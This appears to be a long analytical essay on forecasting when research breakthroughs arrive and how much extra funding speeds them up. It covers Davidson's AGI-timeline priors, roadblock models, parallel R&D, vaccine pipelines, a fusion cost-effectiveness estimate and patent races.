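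A reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, goes further and objects that research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson partly answers this by showing that if an evaluator instead sets the chance of success over a longer period, say 10% in the first 20 years, dividing those years into smaller trials makes almost no difference, though the evaluator must still decide when serious work began.

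### Time or effort as the clock

If each year counts as one trial, a year with ten researchers counts the same as a year with ten thousand. Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far as one trial. At 4.3% growth a year, the average rate for US research from 1930 to 2014, this gives about four trials a year, and at 11% growth about ten. If the number of researchers stops growing, trials become rarer, because each further 1% takes longer to accumulate.

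Davidson derives this clock from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology in a field, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years so far. In Jones's model, A rises each year by δ × L × A^φ, where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects later research. If φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in total research then raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing the breakthrough.

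He rejects the simpler method of counting each researcher-year as one trial. When effort grows exponentially, recent work is always a large share of the total, so past failures never count for much against the coming year's effort. Even after 1,000 years of failure, the rule would give the next year just as high a chance of success. The same objection applies to a Pareto distribution over total effort with a fixed α, which gives a constant hazard when effort grows exponentially. In the table above, that hazard is 0.73% a year, however long the field has failed. Percentage trials avoid this problem because their chance of success is uncertain, so a long run of failure suggests that α is lower than people thought.

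A forecast can change substantially depending on what counts as a trial. Davidson applied the method to artificial general intelligence, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. In 2021, his central estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials and 8% with researcher-years. The second figure was higher because the field was growing unusually fast. He deliberately ignored everything known about what AI systems could do, so these figures illustrate the method and are not a current forecast.

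The main weakness of all these rules is that they ignore visible progress. When experts can see that success is at least five years away, Davidson suggests counting those years as failures in advance. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a working paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen offer a different solution. They use a Pareto distribution to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains, instead of when the breakthrough will come. A model that assumes ignorance is better suited to the first question.

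The rules also work badly when there is a known upper limit. Davidson considers a project that cannot succeed with less than 10^20 units of computation and is 90% likely to succeed by 10^40. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, his rule with v set to 1 puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. A box model, which spreads probability evenly across the tenfold increases in the same range, puts about 14% there. Davidson recommends this kind of model when a credible end-point exists.

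### What failure says about the problem

The models so far assume that enough effort will always succeed. An evaluator can instead assign some probability to the goal being impossible and update it by Bayes' rule. Failure raises this probability, and raises it more the more surprising the failure would be if the goal were possible. Davidson starts with a 20% chance that a goal is impossible and considers 64 years of failure. If a possible goal had a 1 in 20 chance of success in the first year, the chance of impossibility rises to 52%. If it had a 1 in 300 chance, the chance of impossibility rises only to 23%, because even a possible goal would probably have taken longer than 64 years.

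In the box model, failure can lower the probability that a problem is ever solved while raising the chance that the next doubling of effort solves it. Suppose a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable and, if solvable, would take at most 10,000 times today's effort. The next doubling then has a 6% chance of success. If the field reaches 100 times today's effort without success, the probability that the problem is ever solved falls from 80% to 67%, but the chance for the following doubling rises to 10%, because fewer doublings remain before the upper limit. That doubling takes a hundred times as much effort as the first, so the chance of success per researcher-year is still far lower.

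Failure can also mean that people tried the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can create new approaches at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others. Flawed approaches never work, while valid ones succeed at a random time, which tends to be earlier if the problem is easy. The researcher sees only whether an approach has succeeded, so cannot tell a flawed approach from a hard problem.

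In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes six months on average to succeed if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. After about 1.06 years without success, the chance that the first approach is valid has fallen to 41%. The researcher then spends the same time on a second approach, which also fails. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so its chance of being valid rises to 43%.

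This does not necessarily make the first approach more promising, because valid approaches work more slowly on hard problems. In the example, the first approach's expected success rate falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516 a year. Wu says this rate always falls, but the formulas allow exceptions. If each approach starts with a 50% chance of being valid and the researcher spends one year on each, the second failure raises the first approach's rate from 0.255 to 0.256. After the first approach has failed for a long time, it is almost certainly flawed if the problem is easy, so it has a better chance of success if the problem is hard.

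The prospects of a new approach fall too, so the best strategy includes returning to old ones. In the 75% example, the researcher works on the first approach, then the second, then both together for a short time before starting a third. If the difficulty were known, the researcher would never return to an abandoned approach. As more approaches fail, the researcher should also give each one more time before starting another. The researcher should never stop creating new approaches if even a hard problem is solvable, but should eventually stop if "hard" means impossible.

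Total effort alone can therefore be a poor measure of what a field has learned. With the same numbers, two years on a single approach have a 69% chance of success, while one year on each of two approaches has an 80% chance. Failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 57% in the first case and to 69% in the second. If a thousand researcher-years have failed to solve a problem, a newcomer with a different idea should be less discouraged if that effort went into variants of one idea than if it was spread over many.

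### One-off and lasting speed-ups

A project can change the effort side of the model by adding some work once or by raising research speed from then on. In either case, a simple approximation gives the advance when the project is small:

Years saved ≈ extra effort accumulated by the arrival date ÷ effort per year at that date

If annual effort is constant, an extra year's worth of work brings the breakthrough forward by one year, no matter when it would have come. A permanent 2% rise in research speed saves more time the further away the breakthrough is. It saves about ten weeks if the breakthrough is 10 years away, about one year if it is 50 years away (50/1.02 is 49.02), and about two years if it is 100 years away.

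Growth in annual effort changes this comparison. If annual effort grows by 5% a year, it will be 11.5 times today's level in 50 years. The field would then do as much work in about a month as it does in a year today, so adding an extra year's worth of today's work now would bring a breakthrough 50 years away forward by about a month. The table shows the time saved for breakthroughs at other distances, also assuming 5% growth.

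| Years until the breakthrough | Saved by one extra year of today's work | Saved by a permanent 2% rise in annual effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 20 | 4.6 months | 3.0 months |
| 50 | 1.0 month | 4.4 months |
| 100 | 3 days | 4.8 months |

The one-off addition saves more time than the permanent increase if the breakthrough is near, and less if it is far away. The two columns represent different amounts of work. Over 50 years, the permanent increase adds the equivalent of 4.3 years of work at today's rate, most of it in the later decades when the field is large.

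The 2% increase now saves 4.4 months on the 50-year path, not a year, because it multiplies each year's effort without making the field grow any faster. The saving would be a full year only if everything on the path, including the growth of the field, happened 2% faster. An evaluator who hears that a new tool will "speed up research by 2%" therefore needs to know which of these is meant and how long the effect will last. If others would have built the same tool ten years later, the 2% lasts only those ten years and saves about ten weeks on the 50-year path, even with constant annual effort.

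A one-off project, such as a year spent training researchers or building a shared instrument, may add little to the total research done but speed up research for decades. The value of work that only adds to the total depends much more on the breakthrough arriving early. If success is equally likely in every year over a long period and annual effort grows by 5%, half of the expected time saved by a small one-off addition comes from cases in which the breakthrough would have arrived within about 14 years anyway.

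## How do roadblocks change the chance of an early breakthrough?

Many breakthroughs require researchers to first solve or bypass several subproblems, called roadblocks. A single figure for difficulty doesn't show these separate roadblocks because it describes the breakthrough as one problem. A project may clear one roadblock without bringing the breakthrough close, so the project's value depends on how the roadblocks are related.

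Sometimes researchers can start on a roadblock only after clearing the one before it, so the total time is the sum of the times for each. Sometimes they can work on every roadblock at once but must clear them all, so the breakthrough arrives when the last one is cleared. And sometimes each roadblock is on a different route to the same goal, so the breakthrough arrives when the first one is cleared. The table compares these arrangements for three roadblocks that would each take 10 years to clear on average. Each has a constant hazard rate, and progress on one doesn't affect the others.

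| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of a breakthrough within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 30 years | 8% |
| All at once, every one necessary | 18.3 years | 25% |
| All at once, any one sufficient | 3.3 years | 95% |

### Roadblocks in sequence

A field working through a long line of such roadblocks would clear an average of one in 10 years. The number it clears follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 37% chance of none, 37% of exactly one, 18% of exactly two and 8% of three or more. A single problem with the same 30-year average has a 28% chance of being solved within 10 years, because it takes only one lucky success instead of three.

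| Chance of a breakthrough | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem averaging 30 years | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| Three roadblocks averaging 10 years each | 8% | 58% | 94% |
| Two roadblocks averaging 10 years each | 26% | 80% | 98% |

Dividing the work into stages makes very early and very late arrivals less likely, since good luck in one stage tends to offset bad luck in another. The single problem is more likely than all three roadblocks to have been solved by any given year up to about year 36, and less likely after that.

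If a project removes one of the three roadblocks today, the chance of a breakthrough within 10 years rises from 8% to 26%. The eventual probability stays at 100%. The project adds 10 expected years of benefit without discounting, or 4.6 at a discount rate of 3% if the benefits never end. Removing any of the three would do equally well, because the total wait is the sum of the three waits, whatever their order. In practice, researchers can usually remove only the first, unless someone finds a way to bypass a later one. After the first is removed, the breakthrough may still be 20 years away.

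With several roadblocks, the hazard rate also rises the longer we go without a breakthrough. For a single problem, it stays at 3.3% a year. With three roadblocks, it starts at zero and rises to 2% after 10 years without a breakthrough and 5% after 30, because some of the roadblocks have probably been overcome by then. The rules of succession have the opposite effect, since under them each year of failure makes success in the next year look less likely.

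Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy combines the two effects by treating a goal as several independent requirements and applying his rule of succession to each. When v is 1 and the chance of success within a century is 25%, a goal with one requirement has a 3.2% chance of being met in the first decade, compared with 0.8% for a goal with two. Over two centuries, the goal with two requirements is more likely to be met, at 44% compared with 40%. Davidson found a stronger version of this pattern when the requirements had to be met in sequence. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stayed below that of the one-step model for about 50 years.

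Tom Davidson's 2021 report estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036. When he treated each calendar year as a trial, his central estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Extra requirements raised the estimate because he held the chance of success over the field's first century fixed, and 64 years of that century had already passed. He also assumed nothing about how many requirements researchers had already met. Someone who knew that several remained might have to lower the estimate instead.

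### When every roadblock must fall

If two lines of work must both succeed and each takes 20 years on average, they finish after 30 years on average. The first success comes after about 10 years on average, and the other line then needs another 20 because its hazard rate is constant.

Doubling the research speed on one line cuts its average time from 20 years to 10, but the average wait for the breakthrough falls by only 6.7 years, from 30 to 23.3, because the breakthrough still has to wait for the other line whenever that line finishes last. Doubling the speed on the other line as well saves another 8.3 years, so the two projects together save 15 years, although either alone would save only 6.7. Someone who assesses each project on the assumption that the other won't happen will therefore undervalue the pair.

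Speeding up the line of research expected to finish first helps only if it might finish last. If one line is known to need 10 years and the other 30, shortening the first doesn't bring the breakthrough any sooner. Each year cut from the second brings the breakthrough forward by a year until that line also needs only 10 years, after which further cuts make no difference.

Adding requirements lengthens the wait even if people work on all of them at the same time. If six independent lines of research each take 20 years on average, the last one finishes after 49 years on average.

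### The necessary and the neglected

Ascani's case for working on hard, unpopular problems in aging research relies on this arrangement. His rule for funders is to first identify the work necessary for longevity escape velocity, then look for the most neglected part of it, since that part would otherwise be finished last.

Ascani starts from the "hallmarks of aging", nine kinds of biological change that accompany aging, and checks on a public tracker how far therapies for each have advanced. Six look neglected: genomic instability, telomere attrition, epigenetic alterations, deregulated nutrient sensing, loss of proteostasis (the upkeep of a cell's proteins) and mitochondrial dysfunction. Stem cells and senescent cells already attract far more money. An area might lag on the tracker because it is hard rather than neglected, but Ascani expects hard areas to be neglected too, since they are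 too risky for public funders and too far from a product for companies. He would therefore consider tractability, or how much progress extra work can bring, only after necessity and neglect.

Calculation gives this rule considerable support. If a breakthrough requires two lines of research with constant hazard rates, one averaging 10 years and the other 40, the slower line finishes last in 80% of cases. Cutting the slower line's average by 10% brings the breakthrough forward by 3.8 years on average, while cutting the faster line's by 10% saves about four months. If a grant could shorten the faster line by 10%, it would still be better spent on the slower line as long as it shortened that line by at least 0.9%.

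But that is a limit, and some problems will fall below it. A funder who considers tractability last may pay for work that cannot speed up the slow line of research. That work saves no time, even if the slow line is certain to finish last.

Adding researchers to a neglected roadblock may also bring the breakthrough forward less if others will move to that roadblock later. Suppose 45 researchers will clear one roadblock in 20 years, while 5 others work on a second that needs 300 researcher-years. If nobody else ever joined those 5, the second would take 60 years, and hiring 5 more people now would save 30. But suppose everyone moves to the second roadblock once the first is cleared. Without the extra hires, 200 researcher-years of work remain at that point, and the 50 researchers finish it in 4 years, so the breakthrough comes in year 24. With the extra hires, it comes in about year 22, roughly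 two years sooner.

Newcomers can catch up this way only if a larger team can finish the work faster. If the second roadblock requires a trial that follows patients for 20 years, they can't shorten it, and starting the trial now could save most of those 20 years. Ascani's rule is strongest for slow, unavoidable steps that nobody else will begin in time. It is weaker if a step turns out not to be necessary. For example, if therapies could reach longevity escape velocity without fixing telomeres, telomere research would be one route among several.

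### Alternative routes

If any one of several routes is enough for a breakthrough, each extra route shortens the average wait, but by less than the one before. If a single route with a constant hazard rate takes 20 years on average, adding a second, equally good and independent route cuts the average wait to 10 years. A third saves another 3.3 years and a fourth 1.7.

On these assumptions, adding the second route requires no extra work on average. Two teams working for 10 years use the same 20 team-years as one team working for 20, provided that both stop at the first success. The second route saves less time if both routes can fail for the same reason, and it saves none if they always succeed or fail together.

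The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favored parallel projects when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) reworks an example from a paper Nelson published in 1961.

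In Nelson's example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The developers finish a good design if they have one and a poor one otherwise. Each month of delay costs $1 million.

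| Prototypes | Average time | Average cost | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0 months | $90.0 million | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | 50.8 months | $88.0 million | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | 46.5 months | $90.8 million | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | 43.9 months | $96.5 million | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in turn | 65.7 months | $80.4 million | $146.1 million |

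A second prototype saves both time and money because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. At the price Nelson puts on delay, a third is worth its added cost, but a fourth is not.

Nelson compared only simultaneous prototypes. Scherer added the last row, in which the developers build a new prototype only if the previous one turns out poor. This is the cheapest plan in the table if delay costs nothing, but building three prototypes at once is better when saving a month is worth more than about $540,000. Scherer also objects to a fixed price for delay, because people who wait lose the stream of benefits they would have had.

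Most programs can mix the two approaches. Scherer modeled experiments that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, with success worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments run in the first year, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. Spreading them over two years raises the best number to 174 and the chance to 83%, because an early success makes the second batch unnecessary. The average development time rises from 1 year to 1.42, but the plan is substantially more profitable. Adding a third or fourth year makes little further difference.

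The wartime atomic bomb program shows why a funder might pay for routes that look inferior. In 1942 US authorities were backing five ways of producing the bomb's fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favorites in December 1941, but the authorities canceled its plant eleven months later. The example comes from a program that succeeded, though, and Scherer notes there is no systematic evidence on how widely developers use parallel routes.

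### Errors in multiplying stages

Estimating a chance of success stage by stage is sound if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Such estimates often go wrong, and one name for the error is the *multiple stage fallacy*. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's central warning that forecasters must multiply conditional probabilities, not absolute ones.

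One example is the forecaster Nate Silver's list of stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four. When Trump reached that point, prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was not raising the odds for the later stages in the case where Trump had passed the earlier ones.

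A research project can be much more likely to succeed if its stages tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an evaluator gives each of a project's five stages an even chance of success. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all five is 3%. But if the evaluator mainly doubts whether the whole approach is sound, the stages will tend to succeed or fail together. For example, the approach might have an even chance of being sound, with each stage having a 90% chance of success if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each stage still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of passing all five is 30%.

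The same dependence also affects the chance of an early breakthrough. The sequence of three roadblocks averaging 10 years each had an 8% chance of finishing within 10 years. If there is instead an even chance that all three are easy, averaging 5 years each, or all hard, averaging 15, the average total is still 30 years, but the chance of finishing within 10 rises to 18%. Davidson assumes independence but admits that this is fairly unrealistic, since under that assumption two easy requirements give no reason to expect the next to be easy.

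Long lists of stages can also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten stages with a 98% chance each have an 82% chance of all succeeding, but an evaluator who cautiously writes 90% for each gets 35%. Listing an optional step as required has the same effect.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. One is to treat roadblocks in a sequence as if work on all of them started today. Each roadblock in the three-part sequence has a 63% chance of being overcome within 10 years of the start of work on it, and multiplying the three chances together gives 25%. But work on the second and third can't start until the one before is overcome, so the chance of overcoming all three within 10 years is 8%.

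Leaving out a roadblock is just as damaging. An evaluator who counts only two of the three roadblocks will estimate the 10-year chance at 26%, over three times too high. The omitted roadblock is often a late step, such as manufacturing or regulatory approval, which may look like a formality to laboratory researchers.

### A vaccine pipeline

Medical products pass through recorded stages, so an evaluator can use data instead of invented numbers. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) describes the Portfolio-to-Impact model, which follows candidate products from late preclinical work through three phases of human trials. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2020) adapts the model to the 2017 pipeline for 35 diseases and health needs that mainly affect poor countries.

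For an HIV vaccine, the model assumes four stages lasting 3.3, 2.0, 3.7 and 3.5 years, or 12.5 years in all. Their success rates are 41%, 50%, 5% and 40%. Each rate applies to candidates that have passed the previous stage, so the chance of passing all four is the product of the rates, 0.41%. The same steps give the figures for other products.

| Product | Total length | Chance of passing every stage | Preclinical candidates per expected success |
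|---|---|---|---|
| New drug with a proven mechanism | 10.9 years | 10.5% | 10 |
| Vaccine on an established platform | 9.5 years | 9.1% | 11 |
| Vaccine that needs a novel approach | 12.5 years | 2.9% | 35 |
| Vaccine for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria | 12.5 years | 0.41% | 244 |

Each vaccine candidate must pass its own stages in sequence, but only one candidate has to succeed. Young and colleagues found 41 HIV vaccine candidates, some already in trials, and calculated 0.49 expected launches. They rounded this down to zero and concluded that a launch was unlikely. The rounding discards most of the information that matters for valuing research. If the candidates are independent, 0.49 expected launches mean a chance of roughly 40% to 45% that at least one succeeds.

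If the candidates' chances of success aren't independent, the chance of getting any vaccine could be much lower. For example, all 41 candidates might depend on an idea about immunity that has only a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, about five of them would succeed. The expected number of launches would still be 0.49, but the chance of getting any vaccine would be only about 10%.

To estimate arrival dates from the pipeline, an evaluator also needs to know how many candidates will enter it. Young and colleagues count only candidates already in it. Suppose 20 new HIV vaccine candidates start preclinical work every year from now on, with none already in trials. No vaccine can arrive for 12.5 years. After that, successes come at an average rate of 0.082 a year, so the first arrives after another 12.2 years on average, or about 25 years from now.

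Shortening any one stage by a year for every candidate brings that date forward by a year. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 5% to 10% saves 6.1 years, because it halves the wait for the first success. It also raises the chance of a vaccine within 20 years from 46% to 71%. For products that usually fail, better ways of choosing candidates can therefore save far more time than faster trials.

These dates are less precise than they look. Terry and colleagues warn that their model uses single estimates with no allowance for uncertainty and should not be used to predict the timing or success of an individual project. The model also leaves out early discovery and registration, so 12.5 years is too short for a vaccine that still has to be invented. The rates for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria vaccines came from the Gates Foundation and rest on only about 10 to 25 data points each. With 20 data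 points, a 5% success rate means one success. A second success would have doubled the rate and moved the expected vaccine six years closer.

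## How many years does one more project save?

Most new projects join a field that other people already fund. An extra dollar now pays for work that others would otherwise fund later, so it saves the time the field would have taken to spend its last dollar before succeeding. If the solution would have come in year n, when the field spends R(n) dollars a year, the extra dollar makes it arrive 1/R(n) years sooner.

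An extra $1 million therefore saves about five weeks if the field is spending $10 million a year when it succeeds, but only 53 minutes if it is spending $10 billion.

Nobody knows in advance which year that will be, so Cotton-Barratt weights the saving in each year by p(n), the probability that the solution would come in that year. Multiplying by B(n), the present value of having the solution for one more year at that date, gives the value of the earlier arrival:

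Expected benefit of an extra dollar = the sum over all future years n of p(n) × B(n) / R(n)

He then makes three assumptions that shorten the formula. Spending grows at a constant rate, difficulty follows the box model (in which each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success), and the annual benefit grows fast enough to cancel discounting. The result is approximately:

Expected benefit of an extra dollar = p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

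Here R(0) is what the field now spends on the problem each year, and B is the annual benefit of a solution. The field has spent z in total so far, and p is the probability that it will succeed by the time its total spending reaches a larger amount y. The last term is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two totals.

The growth rate of spending doesn't affect the expected time saved by an extra dollar. A field that grows by 10% a year instead of 5% reaches y in about half the time, so success in any given year is about twice as likely. But its later budgets are larger, so an extra dollar saves less time in those years, and the two effects cancel.

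### The fusion estimate

Cotton-Barratt illustrated the formula in 2014 with nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its 2014 level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar would bring 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit. An extra $1 billion would bring fusion forward by an expected eight days, each worth $2.7 billion.

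He offered these inputs as an illustration. According to his companion post, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, he found a figure of $1.5 billion for annual spending in a quick web search, then raised it to $5 billion to allow for non-financial inputs. He put the benefit at a bit over 1% of the world economy, which he called "guesswork". The table changes one input at a time.

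| Change to the 2014 inputs | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| Annual spending of $1.5 billion | $72 |
| Annual benefit of $100 billion | $2.20 |
| 10% chance of success by 100 times the effort | $4.30 |
| 50% chance by 10 times the effort | $43 |
| 50% chance by 10,000 times the effort | $11 |

A tenfold error in the estimated benefit changes the answer tenfold, while a hundredfold error in the estimated effort needed changes it by only a factor of two. This is fortunate because the effort needed is usually the hardest input to judge.

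The logarithm gives less protection if success is impossible for a long time. About half of the $22 comes from cases in which fusion arrives before total spending has doubled. If the 50% chance of success instead lies entirely between ten and 100 times the current total, the benefit falls to about $4, because budgets by then are so large that an extra dollar saves very little time. Cotton-Barratt expects his modelling assumptions to cause an error of no more than a factor of two or three in most cases, but this one alone can change the result by a factor of more than five. The companion post does warn against using the simple formula unless a solution within a decade or two is plausible.

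Fusion spending has risen a good deal since 2014. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the EU's fusion organization, Fusion for Energy, estimates that China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US mobilized or committed €20.35 billion from 2022 to 2025, plus €1.40 billion in cash for ITER, the international experiment under construction in France. That averages €5.4 billion a year, or about $6.4 billion at $1.17 to the euro. At that level of spending, with the other inputs unchanged, an extra dollar would bring about $17 of benefit.

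This estimate is probably too high, partly because private investment has recently been well above its four-year average. Fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in the past year, 70% more than the year before, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). Using that figure for private investment raises total annual spending to about $9.5 billion and lowers the benefit to $11. The new total may count some public funding twice, since World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) describes the previous year's figure from the same survey as a mixture of private and public funding.

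The 2014 figure also included a large allowance for non-financial inputs. The same proportional allowance would raise $6.4 billion to $21 billion and reduce the benefit to about $5 per dollar. But Fusion for Energy's total may overstate spending because it includes commitments, such as the registered capital of two state-backed Chinese companies, which may not have received all of it. These data allow little more precision than a range of $5 to $17 per dollar, which still depends on a guess about the annual benefit.

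The extra years without success barely change the estimate in this model. If total spending has doubled since 2014, success by the original target is less likely, but the target is also closer, and the net effect is to raise the estimate by about 8%. A more optimistic view of fusion would change it more. Of the companies in the survey, 71% expect the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, though companies that need investors have a reason to be optimistic. Assuming a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches ten times today's total, instead of 100 times, would double the estimate.

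### Money freed after success

An extra dollar also leaves the other funders with a spare dollar once the problem is solved. If the solution comes in year n and the interest rate is i, that dollar is worth V/(1 + i)^n today, where V is the value of a dollar held by them relative to one held by you. For a malaria vaccine, Cotton-Barratt suggests V might be 0.8, because the other funders would probably spend the money on useful projects, but perhaps not the best ones.

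Averaged over the possible dates, the freed money is worth about p × V × f / (i × ln(y/z)), where f is the growth rate of spending. With f at 5%, i at 3% and V at 0.8, an extra dollar spent on fusion in 2014 would free about 14 cents, which is negligible compared with $22.

The amount of money freed doesn't depend on how valuable the solution is, so it matters most for modest problems that are close to being solved. If others are certain to solve a problem in three years, a dollar spent on it now frees money worth 73 cents today, so helping costs 27 cents on net. Cotton-Barratt thinks counting this money will rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two for problems worth working on.

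### Research now or a year later

A funder who pays for all the research on a problem faces a different choice. They can spend a dollar on research today, or invest it for a year and do the same research then. Either way, they will have done the same amount of research by the end of next year. Spending now gives them a slightly higher chance of having the solution a year earlier, while waiting earns them interest.

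In the box model, an extra dollar has a k/z chance of solving the problem, where k is p / ln(y/z). If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, spending now gains kB/z and waiting gains i. The funder should keep spending now until total spending reaches kB/i, and then increase it only as fast as that limit grows.

With an interest rate of 3% and k at 1/15, the limit is about twice the annual benefit. That value of k roughly corresponds to an even chance of success by the time total effort reaches 1,000 times the effort so far. A two-thirds chance by 100 times the effort so far would raise the limit to nearly five times the annual benefit, though Cotton-Barratt gives it as about four.

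The world can be treated as a sole funder. If annual fusion spending had grown steadily by 5% a year to $5 billion, the total so far would be about $100 billion. With the 2014 inputs, spending a dollar this year instead of next is then worth $1.09, far more than the 3 cents of interest.

The earlier figure was $22, not $1.09, because in that calculation nobody makes up for the extra dollar later, so total spending stays a dollar ahead until the field succeeds. That lead is worth $1.09 in the first year and then about 5% less each year than the year before, because an extra dollar matters less as the total grows. The yearly amounts add up to $22, which is again the area between the F1 and F0 curves multiplied by the annual benefit. A sole funder who waits a year loses only the first year's $1.09.

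If the annual benefit grows at the rate of interest, the best annual budget for a sole funder is about k × B. For fusion that would be $109 billion. Cotton-Barratt warns that such a budget would need people willing to do the work, and money can't produce trained researchers within a year. The comparison also assumes that research can move freely from one year to the next, which is only approximately true when a laboratory would lose its staff in the meantime.

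### Does twice the money buy twice the progress?

The 1/R(n) rule treats an extra dollar as equal to the average dollar the field already spends, but the extra dollar may well achieve less. A field that doubled its budget could not hire twice as many equally good people, and some of the new work would overlap with existing work. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, however many people are available.

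In a model of research spending for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumes that an extra dollar produces 75% as much progress as the average one. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise the rate of progress by 68% instead of 100%. He considers anything from 40% to 100% reasonable and admits that this is based on little more than intuition. At 75%, the 2014 fusion estimate falls from $22 to $16, and at 40% it falls to $9.

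The correction probably needs to be larger after a sudden jump in funding. A field whose budget grows by a few percent a year can train enough people to keep up. When private funding rises by 70% in one year, companies may spend much of the increase outbidding each other for the same engineers.

### How other funders react

The table shows what happens to the 2014 fusion estimate if other funders change their plans, which Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes they don't.

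| Reaction to an extra dollar of research | Benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| Others spend $1 less ten years later | $9 |
| Others spend $1 less next year | $1.09 |
| Others spend 50 cents more next year | $32 |

If other funders withdraw a dollar next year, the project has only moved a dollar of research forward by a year, as with the sole funder. They still have that dollar, so the project has in effect paid for whatever they do with it. The extra dollar can therefore be worth much less to fusion than to the other causes these funders support.

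Attracting money has the opposite effect, but the $32 comes from $1.50 of spending, a return of about $21 per dollar. Persuading others to join doesn't make the research more productive. It is a gain if their money would otherwise have done less good, and a loss if it would have done more.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that other funders hardly react at first, and that a project would attract money before it displaced any, but he had no data to test this. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026), the industry's annual survey covered 56 fusion companies, up from 23 in 2021, with six new entrants and three withdrawals in the latest year. These counts don't show whether any particular project drew the newcomers in or whether they would have come anyway.

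A project can also duplicate a rival's work. If half the project is duplication, and the results didn't need checking, only the other half brings the breakthrough forward, and the $22 falls to $11. You can't see this in the project's own accounts, because the duplicated half costs as much and looks as productive as the rest.

### Races

Rivals who compete for a prize or a patent can make a breakthrough arrive sooner and still waste much of their effort. Suppose a breakthrough is worth $100 million on the day it arrives, and the first team to make it collects the full amount. Each team pays $10 million at the start and then has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year for making the breakthrough. The discount rate is also 5% a year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

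| Teams | Average wait | Expected present value of the breakthrough | Total cost | Net gain to society | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 years | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 75 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 years | 83.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 2.2 years | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Two teams are best for society. A third would make the breakthrough arrive 3.3 years sooner on average, which is worth $8.3 million but costs $10 million. It enters anyway because it can expect a profit of $15 million, all of it at the expense of the first two teams. More teams enter until there are nine. The breakthrough then arrives almost eight years sooner than with two teams, but the teams' combined costs cancel out its entire value.

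The example simplifies a model from the economist Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Each firm chooses how much to invest at the start, and a larger investment gives it a higher hazard rate. When another rival joins, each firm invests less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because there are more firms. Too many firms enter, and each invests more than is best for society because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances.

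In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), the economists Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research year by year and stop as soon as one of them wins. Each firm then works harder when a rival joins, because the race will probably end sooner, which lowers the total cost of working faster. Backing a new team could therefore save more or less time than the team's own work suggests, depending partly on whether its rivals have already paid their research costs.

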